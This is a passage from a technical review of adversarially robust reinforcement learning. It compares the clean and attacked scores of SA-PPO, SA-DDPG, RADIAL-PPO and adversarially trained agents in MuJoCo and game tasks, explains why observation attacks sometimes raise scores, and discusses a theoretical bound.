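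The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the penalty for a given change in movement larger when the agent acts less randomly. Suppose a disturbance shifts the average movement of a single joint by 0.2. If the agent's movements have a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is ½ × 0.04/0.25 = 0.08. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the penalty is 2, which is 25 times as large.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the idea to deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG. In this algorithm one network estimates $Q(s,a)$ from stored experience, as in DQN, and a second network outputs a single exact movement $\pi(s)$. Training adjusts the second network towards movements that the first one values highly. An exact movement has no spread, so even a tiny change would count as a complete change in the action probabilities. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues imagined bell-shaped noise of standard deviation $\sigma$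 around each movement. For small changes, the SA-DDPG penalty is then approximately

$$\frac{0.8}{\sigma}\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\|_2 .$$

Both penalties require a search for the worst observation $\hat s$. For SA-PPO, ordinary gradient ascent fails if it starts from the true observation. The penalty is zero there, which is its lowest possible value, so its slope is zero as well and the search never moves. Zhang and colleagues tried two solutions. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to every step:

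$$\hat s^{k+1}=\Pi_{B(s)}\Big(\hat s^k+\eta\,\nabla R(\hat s^k)+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi\Big),$$

where $R$ is the penalty for one state, $\eta$ is the step size, $\xi$ is random noise and $\beta$ controls its strength. They took ten such steps for PPO and five for DDPG. The search can miss the worst observation and so underestimate the penalty. Their other solution, convex relaxation, uses bounds on the network's outputs, as SA-DQN does, and can only overestimate it. The true penalty lies somewhere between the two.

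Unlike RADIAL-DQN in Atari, the penalised agents had no head start. They trained for as many steps as the standard agents, 10 million in Humanoid and 2 million in the other tasks. For SA-PPO, the perturbation budget rose from zero over the first three-quarters of training. SA-DDPG trained without the penalty for the first million steps.

### SA-PPO scores in Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' average clean rewards over 50 episodes, with standard deviations.

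| Task | Standard PPO | SA-PPO with SGLD | SA-PPO with convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167.6 ± 541.6 | 3,523.1 ± 329.0 | 3,704.1 ± 2.2 |
| Walker2d | 4,619.5 ± 38.2 | 4,911.8 ± 188.9 | 4,486.6 ± 60.7 |
| Humanoid | 5,270.6 ± 1,074.3 | 6,624.0 ± 25.5 | 6,400.6 ± 156.8 |

In Humanoid, the two penalised agents score 1,353 and 1,130 points higher than the standard agent, or about nine and seven standard errors. In Hopper, they score 11 and 17 per cent higher. Walker2d is less clear, because one SA-PPO agent scores 292 points above the standard agent and the other 133 below. Those two agents' scores are 425 points apart even though they had the same penalty and differed only in how Zhang and colleagues computed it, so a gap of a few hundred points between single agents in Walker2d is weak evidence about the penalty's effect.

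Some of the extra reward may come from falling less often. An episode ends early if Hopper, Walker2d or Humanoid falls over, so an agent that never falls can have a higher average score even if it walks no faster. The standard Humanoid agent's scores had a standard deviation of about 1,074 points across episodes, compared with 26 for the SGLD agent, so the standard agent probably fell in some episodes while the SGLD agent hardly ever did.

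A reviewer of the submitted paper by Zhang and colleagues complained that it gave no standard deviation across training runs, which made the smaller improvements hard to judge. The published paper's plots of repeated training runs are better evidence than the table. In Humanoid, SA-PPO agents consistently outperformed standard ones. Zhang and colleagues report "almost no performance drop" in Hopper and Walker2d, so the gains of 11 and 17 per cent in Hopper do not seem typical. A small gain could still have gone undetected, because with 15 runs per method the averages must differ by about 0.7 of the standard deviation between runs to stand out clearly from chance.

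The size of the Humanoid gain also depends on how well the standard agent was tuned. Zhang and colleagues began with published PPO settings that another group had found by systematic search. With these, the standard agent scored only about 2,000 points in Humanoid. Zhang and colleagues then searched again, chose new learning rates and raised its score to about 5,000. SA-PPO scored about as well with the old settings as with the new ones, so its penalty at least made training in Humanoid less sensitive to poor settings. Better tuning of the standard agent cut SA-PPO's lead from roughly 4,500 points to 1,353, and still better tuning might cut it further. However, they gave SA-PPO the settings they had chosen for PPO, which should favour the standard agent.

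SA-PPO had one advantage in tuning, since Zhang and colleagues chose its penalty weight from six values between 0.003 and 1. If the weight made no difference and they had kept the agent with the highest reward without attacks, the best of six runs would on average score about 1.3 standard deviations above a typical run. They were looking for robust agents, so the real effect of this selection was probably smaller. But the weight does make a difference, since *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that a Hopper agent with a weight of 1 earned only 1,436 points, less than half the standard agent's score.

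### SA-DDPG scores and the number of sensor readings

Zhang and colleagues trained 11 agents with DDPG for each combination of method and task. In the table, the number of sensor readings is the number of values in an observation.

| Task | Sensor readings | Standard DDPG | SA-DDPG with SGLD | SA-DDPG with convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3,302 | 3,068 | 3,128 |
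| Reacher | 11 | −4.37 | −5.38 | −5.24 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 1,870 | 3,318 | 4,540 |
| Ant | 111 | 1,487 | 2,186 | 2,254 |

The penalty raised reward without attacks by about half in Ant, and in Walker2d the agent trained with convex relaxation received more than twice as much as the standard agent. Both SA-DDPG agents did worse than the standard agent in Hopper and Reacher. The Hopper losses were 5 and 7 per cent, or about 1.4 and 2.1 standard errors, while the Reacher losses were about 2.4 and 3.1 standard errors.

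Each score comes from the agent whose reward under attack was the median of the 11. This is a fair way to report robustness, but that agent's clean reward may not be typical. Standard agents all do badly under strong attacks, so their ranking under attack may have little to do with how well they perform without an attack. In Walker2d, the chosen standard agent's clean scores averaged 1,870, with a standard deviation of 1,418. Choosing another of the 11 might have given a very different comparison.

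Zhang and colleagues suggested that the benefit appears in tasks where the agent observes many sensor readings. They pointed to Humanoid, which has 376 readings and is hard to train, and to Ant and Walker2d. The DDPG results fit this idea, since both tasks with 17 or more readings show gains and none of the others do. The PPO results fit less well. Humanoid shows the clearest gain, but both SA-PPO agents in the table also beat the standard agent in Hopper, which has only 11 readings. In Walker2d, which has 17, one SA-PPO agent beat the standard agent and the other scored lower.

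The 2021 results count strongly against the suggestion. Zhang and colleagues tested PPO in Ant, a task with 111 readings, where the standard agent scored 5,687 and SA-PPO scored 4,292, a loss of 25 per cent. In HalfCheetah, which has 17 readings like Walker2d, SA-PPO scored 3,632 compared with 7,117 for the standard agent. The perturbation budget in both tasks was 0.15, two to three times the budget for Hopper and Walker2d, and a larger budget may reduce clean reward more. But the SA-DDPG agents that gained in Ant trained with a budget of 0.2, so a large budget alone cannot explain the loss there.

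The standard agent's weakness predicts the gains better than the number of sensor readings does. The two tasks in which SA-DDPG gained were Ant and Walker2d, where standard DDPG scored far below standard PPO. In Ant, standard DDPG scored 1,487, about a quarter of PPO's score. In Walker2d, it scored 1,870, while PPO scored 4,619.5. Standard DDPG had less room to improve in Hopper, where it did slightly better than standard PPO, and in InvertedPendulum, where it already had the maximum score of 1,000. Even after its large gain in Walker2d, SA-DDPG only came close to standard PPO, and in Ant it remained far behind. If the penalty mainly improves training runs that would otherwise go badly, it should help most where the standard algorithm struggles. A large number of sensor readings is one possible reason it struggles.

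### RADIAL-PPO scores and the strength of the standard agent

Oikarinen and colleagues changed PPO's own objective instead of adding a separate penalty for changes in movement. In the robust part of RADIAL-PPO's loss, they replaced the new probability in PPO's ratio of new to old with

$$\hat\pi(a_t|s_t)=\begin{cases}\underline\pi(a_t|s_t) & \text{if } \hat A_t\ge 0,\\ \overline\pi(a_t|s_t) & \text{if } \hat A_t<0,\end{cases}$$

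where $\underline\pi$ and $\overline\pi$ are lower and upper bounds on the probability that the agent could give the action at any observation within the budget. (For continuous movements these are probability densities.) Training therefore tries to keep good actions likely and bad ones unlikely even when something disturbs the observation. SA-PPO discourages every change in movement, whether it would cost reward or not, but RADIAL-PPO takes account of how well each action turned out. Oikarinen and colleagues gave the standard and robust parts equal weight.

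All the agents trained for about 4.1 million steps. RADIAL-PPO spent the first quarter of those steps on the standard loss, so it got no more training than the others. The table gives average clean rewards over 50 episodes, with standard errors.

| Task | Standard PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,635.3 ± 50.7 | 3,776.4 ± 186.0 | 5,251.6 ± 10.4 |
| Hopper | 2,740.7 ± 125.8 | 3,585.0 ± 56.4 | 3,737.5 ± 4.4 |
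| HalfCheetah | 5,566.0 ± 8.7 | 4,175.0 ± 29.9 | 4,724.3 ± 10.6 |

In Walker2d, RADIAL-PPO leads Oikarinen and colleagues' standard agent by 1,616 points, or 44 per cent, which is far too large a gap to come from differences between episodes. But Zhang and colleagues, whose code Oikarinen and colleagues used, had a standard agent that scored 4,619.5 in the same task after about half as much training. RADIAL-PPO leads that agent by 632 points, or 14 per cent. This is less than the 984-point gap between the two standard agents, so the size of RADIAL-PPO's lead depends largely on which one it is compared with.

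The same thing happens on a smaller scale in Hopper, where RADIAL-PPO's lead falls from 997 points in its own comparison to 570 over Zhang and colleagues' standard agent. In HalfCheetah, RADIAL-PPO scored 15 per cent below the standard agent that Oikarinen and colleagues trained and 34 per cent below a stronger one, which scored 7,117 in the 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues. Comparisons across papers are imperfect because the training settings can differ, but these show that the standard agents in the RADIAL-PPO comparison were not the best that PPO could produce.

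Both robust methods lowered the clean reward in HalfCheetah and gave no advantage under attacks with moderate budgets. Oikarinen and colleagues' standard agent still scored 5,179 when attacked with a budget of 0.075, more than either robust agent scored without an attack. Its score collapsed only when the budget reached 0.15, falling to 1,484. One possible reason for the robust agents' lower clean rewards is that a HalfCheetah episode always runs for its full length, so steadier movement cannot add reward by prolonging the episode. Another is that running fast may require abrupt changes of movement. A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper asked more generally whether the penalty would do substantial harm in a task where the best policy has to change sharply between nearby states. None of these experiments tested either explanation.

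### Training on attacked observations

When Zhang and colleagues attacked PPO agents during training, clean reward collapsed in Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d. Hopper agents scored 174 with half of the training steps attacked and 6.1 with all of them attacked. Humanoid agents scored 234 and 141 respectively, and Walker2d agents scored below zero. DDPG agents' scores fell less. With half the steps attacked, their Hopper score fell from 3,302 to 2,694 and their Ant score stayed at about 1,500. With all steps attacked, their Hopper score fell to 973 and their Walker2d score to 462.

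For PPO, the attack in these experiments was weak. It searched for the nearby observation $\hat s$ with the lowest estimated value $V(\hat s)$. Such an observation looks like a bad situation, but the action the agent takes in response may be harmless in the robot's true state. The agent trained on misleading observations without making the mistakes that a strong attack would cause.

Zhang and colleagues took this approach from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Tang and colleagues, 2017), which reported the opposite result. Its robustly trained agents earned more than standard ones at the default physical values on which the agents had trained, and also when the researchers varied properties such as the mass of a cart or the length of its pole. The researchers averaged 100 episodes for each setting over four training seeds. However, the robust agents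 probably had more training in total, as RADIAL-DQN did in Atari, because the researchers first trained a standard agent and then continued its training under attack.

Training on critic attacks does not always make agents collapse. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues again trained PPO agents on these attacks, which are guided by an estimate of value, and this time the agents worked. They also trained agents against a learned attacker, a second network that uses reinforcement learning to find the disturbances within the budget that most reduce the agent's reward. The agent and the attacker took turns training. Some agents had a memory of earlier observations, which can help an agent recognise that its present observation is wrong. Clean rewards for agents of median robustness were as follows.

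| Task | Standard, no memory | Critic attack, no memory | Learned attacker, no memory | Standard, with memory | Learned attacker, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,755 | 2,559 | 3,060 | 3,487 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 4,058 | 3,138 | 2,785 | 3,920 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 3,469 | 4,894 | 5,696 | 5,612 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,241 | 5,417 | 5,609 | 5,766 |

Every agent without memory that was trained under attack scored 9 to 39 per cent lower than the standard agent. Li and colleagues also found losses under full adversarial training. The Hopper agent trained on critic attacks scored 2,755, compared with 174 in the earlier experiment, so much of the earlier failure must have come from how Zhang and colleagues carried out the training. They note in the 2021 paper that training the agent's networks on the true states instead of the disturbed observations gave worse results,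 which may explain part of the difference.

Among the agents with memory, training against the learned attacker appears to raise clean reward by 14 per cent in Hopper and 41 per cent in Walker2d. The Walker2d gain again depends on comparison with a weak standard agent. Adding memory to standard PPO cut its score there from 4,472 to 2,785, and robust training recovered only part of the loss. Hopper was the only environment where the robust agent with memory beat both standard agents.

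*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test tasks for robust reinforcement learning, reports a more favourable but tentative result. PPO agents trained with disturbances in HalfCheetah and then tested without them may earn more reward. Some of those disturbances altered the reward signal rather than the observations, so the result is only loosely relevant to observation attacks.

### Opponents that push the robot

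Earlier work disturbed the robot's body instead of its observations. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained an agent together with an opponent that applied forces to the robot, for example to Hopper's foot or HalfCheetah's torso and feet. The agent received the task's reward $r$ and the opponent received $-r$. The agent trained for some iterations against a fixed opponent, then the opponent trained against the fixed agent, and the cycle repeated. Unlike an observation attack, a push changes the environment's true state, and the agent sees that state correctly.

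Pinto and colleagues wanted agents that would cope with the worst conditions they might meet. In place of the average return $\rho$ over all conditions, they aimed to raise

$$\mathbb E\big[\rho \mid \rho\le Q_\alpha(\rho)\big],$$

the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, where $Q_\alpha(\rho)$ is the return that marks the edge of that fraction. The opponent's job was to produce those cases. A stronger opponent corresponds to a smaller and harsher fraction, although one that is too strong makes learning unstable or prevents the agent from doing the task at all.

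Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task by each method, far more than in most of the other comparisons. The standard agents used trust region policy optimisation, a predecessor of PPO that also limits the size of each update. When nothing pushed the robot, agents trained with an opponent had a higher average reward than standard agents in all four tasks they plotted: HalfCheetah, Swimmer (a three-part swimming robot), Hopper and Walker2d. The results differ when only the best policy from each method is compared.

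| Task | Best standard policy | Best policy trained with an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |

The best policies trained with an opponent scored 7 per cent higher than the best from standard training in HalfCheetah and 8 per cent higher in Walker2d, but about 1 per cent lower in Swimmer and Hopper. In Hopper, standard training could find a policy as good as any found with an opponent, but its average over 50 runs was lower and its results varied much more. The opponent therefore made good policies more common there but did not improve the best one. Pinto and colleagues remark that in hard tasks such as Walker2d, only a small fraction of ordinary runs produces a stable walk. Making good policies more common could therefore raise the average score a lot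 in such tasks.

They explain the benefit by comparing their opponent to hard-example mining, in which developers train a classifier mostly on the cases it gets wrong. An agent that walks undisturbed rarely comes close to falling. An opponent repeatedly pushes it close to falling, and the agent learns to recover. This skill can help even when nothing pushes the robot, because its own imperfect movements will sometimes unbalance it. The score comparison did not include agents trained with random pushes, so it cannot show whether the opponent had to learn where to push or whether any varied experience would have helped.

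This explanation does not directly apply to SA-PPO, which produced the Humanoid gain. Zhang and colleagues did not disturb the agent's experience, so nothing pushed it into unfamiliar positions. If SA-PPO agents reached more varied or more useful states than standard agents did, it must have been because their own behaviour changed.

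## Tests in which disturbing the input raised the score

Some agents score higher with disturbed observations than with clean ones. The rises that Oikarinen and colleagues found in video games could be due to chance, because each is only about one standard error. Several rises in simulated robot tasks are too large to be due to chance. In the largest, an attack raised a Hopper agent's average reward by half, from 2,101 to 3,156. The disturbance probably kept the agent from making mistakes it would otherwise have made.

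### Small rises in Freeway, CoinRun and Jumper

Oikarinen and colleagues attacked their agents with projected gradient descent (PGD) at budgets of 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. The table gives the largest rise in score for each of three robustly trained agents, with standard errors. The CoinRun and Jumper scores come from the levels the agents trained on.

| Agent and game | Undisturbed | Attacked | Budget | Rise in standard errors |
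|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN, Freeway | 33.2 ± 0.19 | 33.4 ± 0.13 | 3/255 | 0.9 |
| RADIAL-PPO, CoinRun | 7.12 ± 0.14 | 7.34 ± 0.14 | 5/255 | 1.1 |
| RADIAL-PPO, Jumper | 6.59 ± 0.15 | 6.83 ± 0.15 | 5/255 | 1.1 |

The last column shows each rise divided by the standard error of the difference, which is about 0.23 for Freeway. An attack with no effect on the average score would still produce a rise of at least one standard error in about one test in six. The Freeway rise is four extra road crossings over 20 games. SA-DQN's Freeway score also rose, from 30.0 to 30.05, which is one extra crossing over 20 games.

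These are also the most favourable figures from a larger set. Oikarinen and colleagues reported 18 attacked scores for RADIAL-PPO, covering three games, three attack budgets, and both training and new levels. Eight are higher than the undisturbed score and ten are lower. On new Jumper levels, the attack with a budget of 5/255 lowered the score from 3.85 to 3.59, slightly more than it raised the score on the training levels.

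In Freeway, RADIAL-DQN's score also rose at the smallest budget, from 33.2 to 33.35. Its action certification rate at that budget was 99.8 per cent, so the attack could have changed at most about one action in 500. One changed action can occasionally alter the rest of a game, but chance differences between games are a simpler explanation.

### Larger rises in robot tasks

The first four rows below are from Zhang and colleagues and the last three from Li and colleagues. Both groups reported standard deviations over 50 episodes, so the standard errors are those values divided by $\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07$. Random noise shifts each sensor reading by a random amount within the budget, and the critic attack shows the agent the nearby observation with the lowest estimated value.

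| Agent and task | Disturbance | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO, Humanoid | Random noise | 5,271 ± 152 | 5,648 ± 12 | 2.5 |
| SA-PPO (SGLD), Hopper | Critic attack | 3,523 ± 47 | 3,666 ± 1 | 3.1 |
| SA-PPO (SGLD), Walker2d | Critic attack | 4,912 ± 27 | 5,019 ± 9 | 3.8 |
| SA-PPO (convex relaxation), Walker2d | Critic attack | 4,487 ± 9 | 4,572 ± 7 | 7.5 |
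| RADIAL-PPO, Hopper | Critic attack | 3,254 ± 101 | 3,706 ± 2 | 4.5 |
| Full adversarial training, Ant | Random noise | 1,709 ± 80 | 2,026 ± 5 | 4.0 |
| Full adversarial training, Hopper | Critic attack | 2,101 ± 83 | 3,156 ± 75 | 9.4 |

The Humanoid result is the least secure of these. Its average rose by 378 points, and the standard deviation fell from 1,074 to 87. A few early falls in the undisturbed episodes could produce both changes. If the undisturbed agent scored about 5,650 whenever it stayed upright, its average and standard deviation would be consistent with falls in about 11 per cent of episodes, or five or six out of 50, with an average of about 2,200 points in those episodes. If noise had no effect on the risk of falling, and the agent fell in five of the 100 episodes, half of them with noise, all five falls would be in the undisturbed half about 3 per cent of the time. Zhang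 and colleagues report 75 attacked scores, so one such coincidence would not be very surprising.

Li and colleagues later trained new standard PPO agents for Humanoid, and the rise nearly disappeared. The agent they reported scored 5,227 undisturbed and 5,320 with random noise. That difference is about half a standard error if they again used 50 episodes. The critic attack had raised the score of Zhang and colleagues' agent to 5,495, but it lowered the new agent's score to 4,232.

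Random variation between episodes is not a plausible explanation for the Hopper agent's gain in the last row. Li and colleagues trained this agent against the strongest attack they could compute at each step, and the critic attack then raised its reward by 1,055 points. Under that attack, it scored about as well as their standard Hopper agent did when unattacked (3,081). They chose it as the median of 17 trained agents, ranked by performance with and without attacks, so it was not simply their most extreme result. The other 16 may still have responded differently to the critic attack.

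Li and colleagues define an agent's robustness as the change in its return under attack divided by its undisturbed return, and they write that this value is never above zero. But for the Hopper agent under the critic attack it is +0.50, which means the attack raised the agent's return by half. Their claim holds for the strongest possible attack but not for every attack.

Some smaller rises are just as hard to attribute to chance. Li and colleagues' SA-PPO agent for Humanoid averaged 6,315 undisturbed and 6,385 under the critic attack, with standard deviations across episodes of 12 and 10. The 70-point rise adds only 1 per cent to the reward, but it is nearly six times the larger standard deviation. Li and colleagues also report a rise from 3,518 to 3,662 for SA-PPO in Hopper, but this is so close to Zhang and colleagues' result that both groups may have tested the same released agent.

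### When a changed action helps

According to Oikarinen and colleagues, an untargeted PGD attack can raise the score because it only changes the agent's actions, and the agent's original path through the game was not necessarily the best one.

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the performance-difference identity, makes this precise. It usually goes back to work by Sham Kakade and John Langford in 2002, which Zhang and colleagues cite alongside a related bound. The advantage of an action is

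$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

the return from taking action $a$ once and then following the agent's ordinary policy $\pi$, minus the return from following $\pi$ throughout. Let $\pi'$ be the agent's behaviour when something disturbs its observations. The disturbance leaves the true state alone, so $\pi'$ is just another policy in the same environment.

On average, the advantage of the action taken at step $t$ equals $r_t+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t)$. Now add these advantages along an episode in which the agent follows $\pi'$, discounting each by $\gamma^t$. The value of every later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The rewards add up to the disturbed agent's return, and only the value of the starting state remains to be subtracted:

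$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^\pi(s_0)=\mathbb E_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A disturbance therefore raises the return only if it leads the agent to take actions with positive advantage and the gains from these outweigh the losses from actions with negative advantage. Under an optimal policy, no action has a positive advantage in any state, so no disturbance can raise the return.

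The size of a rise is also a minimum for how far the agent's score was below the best policy's. Disturbance raised the fully adversarially trained Hopper agent's score by 1,055 points, so, apart from sampling error, some policy must earn at least that much more than the agent did undisturbed. But a poor agent does not always gain. Li and colleagues' fully adversarially trained HalfCheetah agent scored 1,412 undisturbed, 72 per cent less than the standard agent, and none of their six attacks raised its score. Better actions were available, but the disturbances did not cause the agent to take them.

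The identity applies to whichever return is being measured. Published scores leave out the discount and, in Atari, the reward clipping used in training, so a disturbance could still raise the published score of an agent that was optimal for its training reward.

### An agent stuck in a loop

Consider an agent that repeats a useless action for all 20 steps of an episode. Leaving the loop would pay 10 points and end the episode, but the agent never leaves, so it scores 0. Now suppose that random noise in its observations makes it leave with probability 0.1 at each step. The chance that it is still stuck after 20 steps is $0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$, so its expected score is

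$$10\,(1-0.9^{20})\approx 8.8 .$$

The performance-difference identity gives the same answer, with $\gamma=1$ because the example has no discount. For the stuck agent, leaving has an advantage of 10 and staying has 0. Each step in the loop therefore contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average. The disturbed agent spends an average of 8.8 steps there, so its average score rises by 8.8. This is still below the 10 that an optimal agent would earn by leaving at once.

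The benefit shrinks if the noise can also cause harmful actions. Suppose that at each step the noise makes the agent leave with probability 0.1 and fall into a pit with probability 0.1, which ends the episode with no reward. The noise still helps the stuck agent, whose expected score is then about 4.9. But it hurts an agent that would have left at the first step, because a 0.1 chance of falling into the pit instead reduces that agent's expected score from 10 to 9.

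Random noise is better suited to breaking loops than a fixed attack. If the screen does not change and the attack always computes the same disturbance for it, an agent that always takes its preferred action will make the same choice every time. The attack then either frees the agent at the first step or leaves it stuck, and it could even trap an agent that was not in a loop before. (Noise that varies from step to step also differs from randomized smoothing, in which the agent averages over many noisy observations before it acts.)

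### Agents tested without their usual randomness

In CoinRun and Jumper, disturbing the input may really have raised the score. In their main tests, Oikarinen and colleagues had PPO agents always take their most probable action, without the randomness used in training. An agent that would eventually have got past an obstacle by chance can then repeat one failed move until time runs out. Both games award 10 points for finishing a level and nothing otherwise, so an agent that stays stuck scores nothing.

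When Oikarinen and colleagues restored the random choices, RADIAL-PPO's score without an attack on its training levels rose from 7.12 to 7.98 in CoinRun and from 6.59 to 8.09 in Jumper, where the agent finished about 150 more levels out of every 1,000. These gains are about 4.5 and 8 standard errors, much clearer than the rises under attack. In FruitBot, where no attack had raised the score, random choices lowered it from 28.03 to 24.59.

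With random choices restored, the attack with a budget of 5/255 changed the CoinRun score from 7.98 to 7.94 and the Jumper score from 8.09 to 8.21. The CoinRun rise disappeared and the Jumper rise fell by half, to about 0.7 standard errors. This would be expected if the attack had been helping the agent escape from places where it got stuck, because the agent's own randomness would already do that. But the original rises were so small that they could also have shrunk by chance.

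An attack is also a poor substitute for an agent's own randomness. On its CoinRun training levels, the standard PPO agent scored 8.31 when it always took its most probable action and 9.27 when it sampled actions according to their probabilities. The attack with a budget of 5/255 reduced the first score to 3.32. Training had given good actions high probabilities, so sampling usually produced sensible choices, while the attack moved the agent away from its most probable action.

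### Weak attacks and misleading value estimates

Oikarinen and colleagues took the higher scores as a sign that untargeted PGD is a weak attack. It succeeds as soon as the agent ranks any other action above the one it preferred, and that action will often be one it had ranked almost as high, so switching to it does little harm.

Their own stricter test, Greedy Worst-Case Reward, shows how much PGD can miss. At each step, it uses bounds to list every action that a disturbance might cause, then makes the agent take the one with the lowest estimated value. In RoadRunner, SA-DQN scored 45,870 undisturbed and 44,300 under PGD with a budget of 1/255, but zero in the stricter test. The bounds may include actions that no real disturbance could cause, so the zero may exaggerate the danger. Even so, a small effect under PGD is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

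Critic attacks do try to lower the agent's return, and they can fail because they rely on the wrong estimate. To do harm, an attacker needs an observation that produces a bad action in the robot's true state. For an agent whose action is $\pi(\hat s)$ at observation $\hat s$, the right search is

$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s)} Q^\pi\big(s,\pi(\hat s)\big).$$

The attacker can always leave the observation unchanged, so if it knew $Q^\pi$ exactly and searched perfectly, the agent would never choose an action with a positive advantage. By the performance-difference identity, the return could not rise. But PPO does not learn $Q$, so the attack in these tests looks for the observation $\hat s$ that minimises $V(\hat s)$ instead, and the agent's response to that observation may be useful. For example, a walking robot that appears to be moving too slowly might push harder and travel further. Neither group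 tested whether this is why the critic attack so often raised scores.

Zhang and colleagues designed the Robust Sarsa attack to avoid the problem. They train a new network to estimate $Q^\pi$ by observing how the trained agent acts. They also penalise the network if a tiny change in an action greatly changes the action's estimated value, because such an estimate would misdirect the attack.

The attack is much stronger with the penalty. In Hopper, it reduced a standard PPO agent's score from 3,168 to 779 with the penalty, but only to 2,757 without it. In Ant, an SA-DDPG agent scored 1,820 when attacked with the penalty. When attacked without it, the agent scored 2,380, which was 126 more than it scored undisturbed, or about two standard errors.

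The agents with the best-known score increases did badly under this stronger attack. Li and colleagues' Hopper agent fell from 3,156 under the critic attack to 1,001, and the Humanoid agent fell from 5,648 under random noise to 1,036. A score that rises under one attack therefore does not show that an agent is robust.

### Why this does not explain better undisturbed scores

Mistakes that a disturbance would correct cannot by themselves explain why robustly trained agents sometimes outscore standard agents when neither is disturbed. Both agents see the true observations in that test, so the robustly trained agent must choose better actions from them.

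Noise raises the stuck agent's expected score to 8.8 but does not change the agent, which scores 0 again once the noise stops. To keep the benefit, the agent would have to learn from the episodes in which it left the loop. That could happen if noise disturbed its actions during training, because PPO makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. SA-PPO agents cannot learn this way because they gather experience from undisturbed observations. SA-PPO's smoothness penalty also discourages the changes in action that could let a disturbance correct a mistake.

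The agent with the largest rise scored poorly without the attack. With no disturbance, Li and colleagues' Hopper agent earned 32 per cent less than their standard agent, and the Ant agent that gained 317 points from random noise earned 68 per cent less.

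## The argument that a smoother policy earns more

One explanation for the higher clean scores is that smooth policies are better in many tasks. A tiny change in what an agent observes is seldom a good reason to act differently, so an agent that does act differently is probably making a mistake in one of the two cases. Training that discourages these changes in action might then remove mistakes as well as making the agent harder to attack. The argument is plausible, especially for robots, but it depends on the conjecture that sensitivity to attacks leads to mistakes on clean input.

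### The steps of the argument

Shen, Li and colleagues set out most of the steps in this argument in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (2020). Where states vary continuously, the environment usually moves smoothly from one state to the next, and they infer from this that similar states call for similar actions. They add that in MuJoCo, differential equations with some smoothness can describe the best policy.

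Shen and colleagues next argue that deep networks can be extremely non-smooth, based on earlier research in which small changes to a network's input greatly changed its output. Several techniques exist for training smoother networks in supervised learning, but they say that most of these work poorly in reinforcement learning, where the training data have complex dependencies.

Shen and colleagues then propose a smoothness penalty much like SA-PPO's and argue that it narrows the search for a good policy. With 20 states in a row and two actions, for example, there are $2^{20}$, about a million, ways to assign an action to each state, but only 40 of them switch action at most once along the row. If the best policy is one of the 40, an agent that considers only those needs far less data to find it. A smaller network would also narrow the search, but they note that small networks often perform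 worse.

They offer these steps as motivation for their penalty, not as proven results. Zhang and colleagues, after reporting the gain in Humanoid, suggested only that a robust objective can help even without an attacker. A reviewer of their paper made the link to smoothness, writing that the penalty might be useful without attacks because it enforces "a type of smoothness prior", a built-in preference for smooth policies. Another reviewer pointed out that supervised learning already had the same penalty under the name virtual adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance to penalties that prevent overfitting, but say that the justification for the penalty in reinforcement learning is their own theory, which is about losses under attack.

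### What Theorem 5 proves

The main result behind the penalty is Theorem 5 in Zhang and colleagues' paper. Let $\nu^*$ be the strongest attack on a policy $\pi$. Then

$$\max_s\big[V^\pi(s)-V^{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\big]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),$$

$$\alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest size of a single reward. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common.

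The proof treats the attacked agent as a second policy in the same environment and applies an existing bound on the difference between two policies' returns. One part of $\alpha$ accounts for the reward lost directly by changing actions. The much larger part, with $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator, accounts for the worse states those actions can lead to.

A reviewer asked whether $1-\gamma$ could replace $(1-\gamma)^2$, which would make the bound about 100 times smaller when $\gamma=0.99$. A version of Liang and colleagues' path beside a bomb shows that it could not. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step along the path and nothing after stepping on the bomb. On clean input it never does so, and its return is 100. If an attack gives it a 1 per cent chance of stepping on the bomb at each step, its return is

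$$\frac{0.99}{1-0.99\times0.99}\approx 50 .$$

In this example, changing the action probabilities by 0.01 halves the return. The reviewer's version of the bound would limit the loss to 2. Theorem 5 gives a limit of 198, which is more than the agent could lose, but for very small changes its bound is only about twice the true loss here. The constant is large mainly because small changes in behaviour can add up to large losses.

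The theorem limits the difference between clean and attacked returns, and that difference can be zero for a very poor policy. An agent that ignores its observations has a total variation distance of zero, so an attack costs it nothing, however little it earns. The inequality can also be rearranged:

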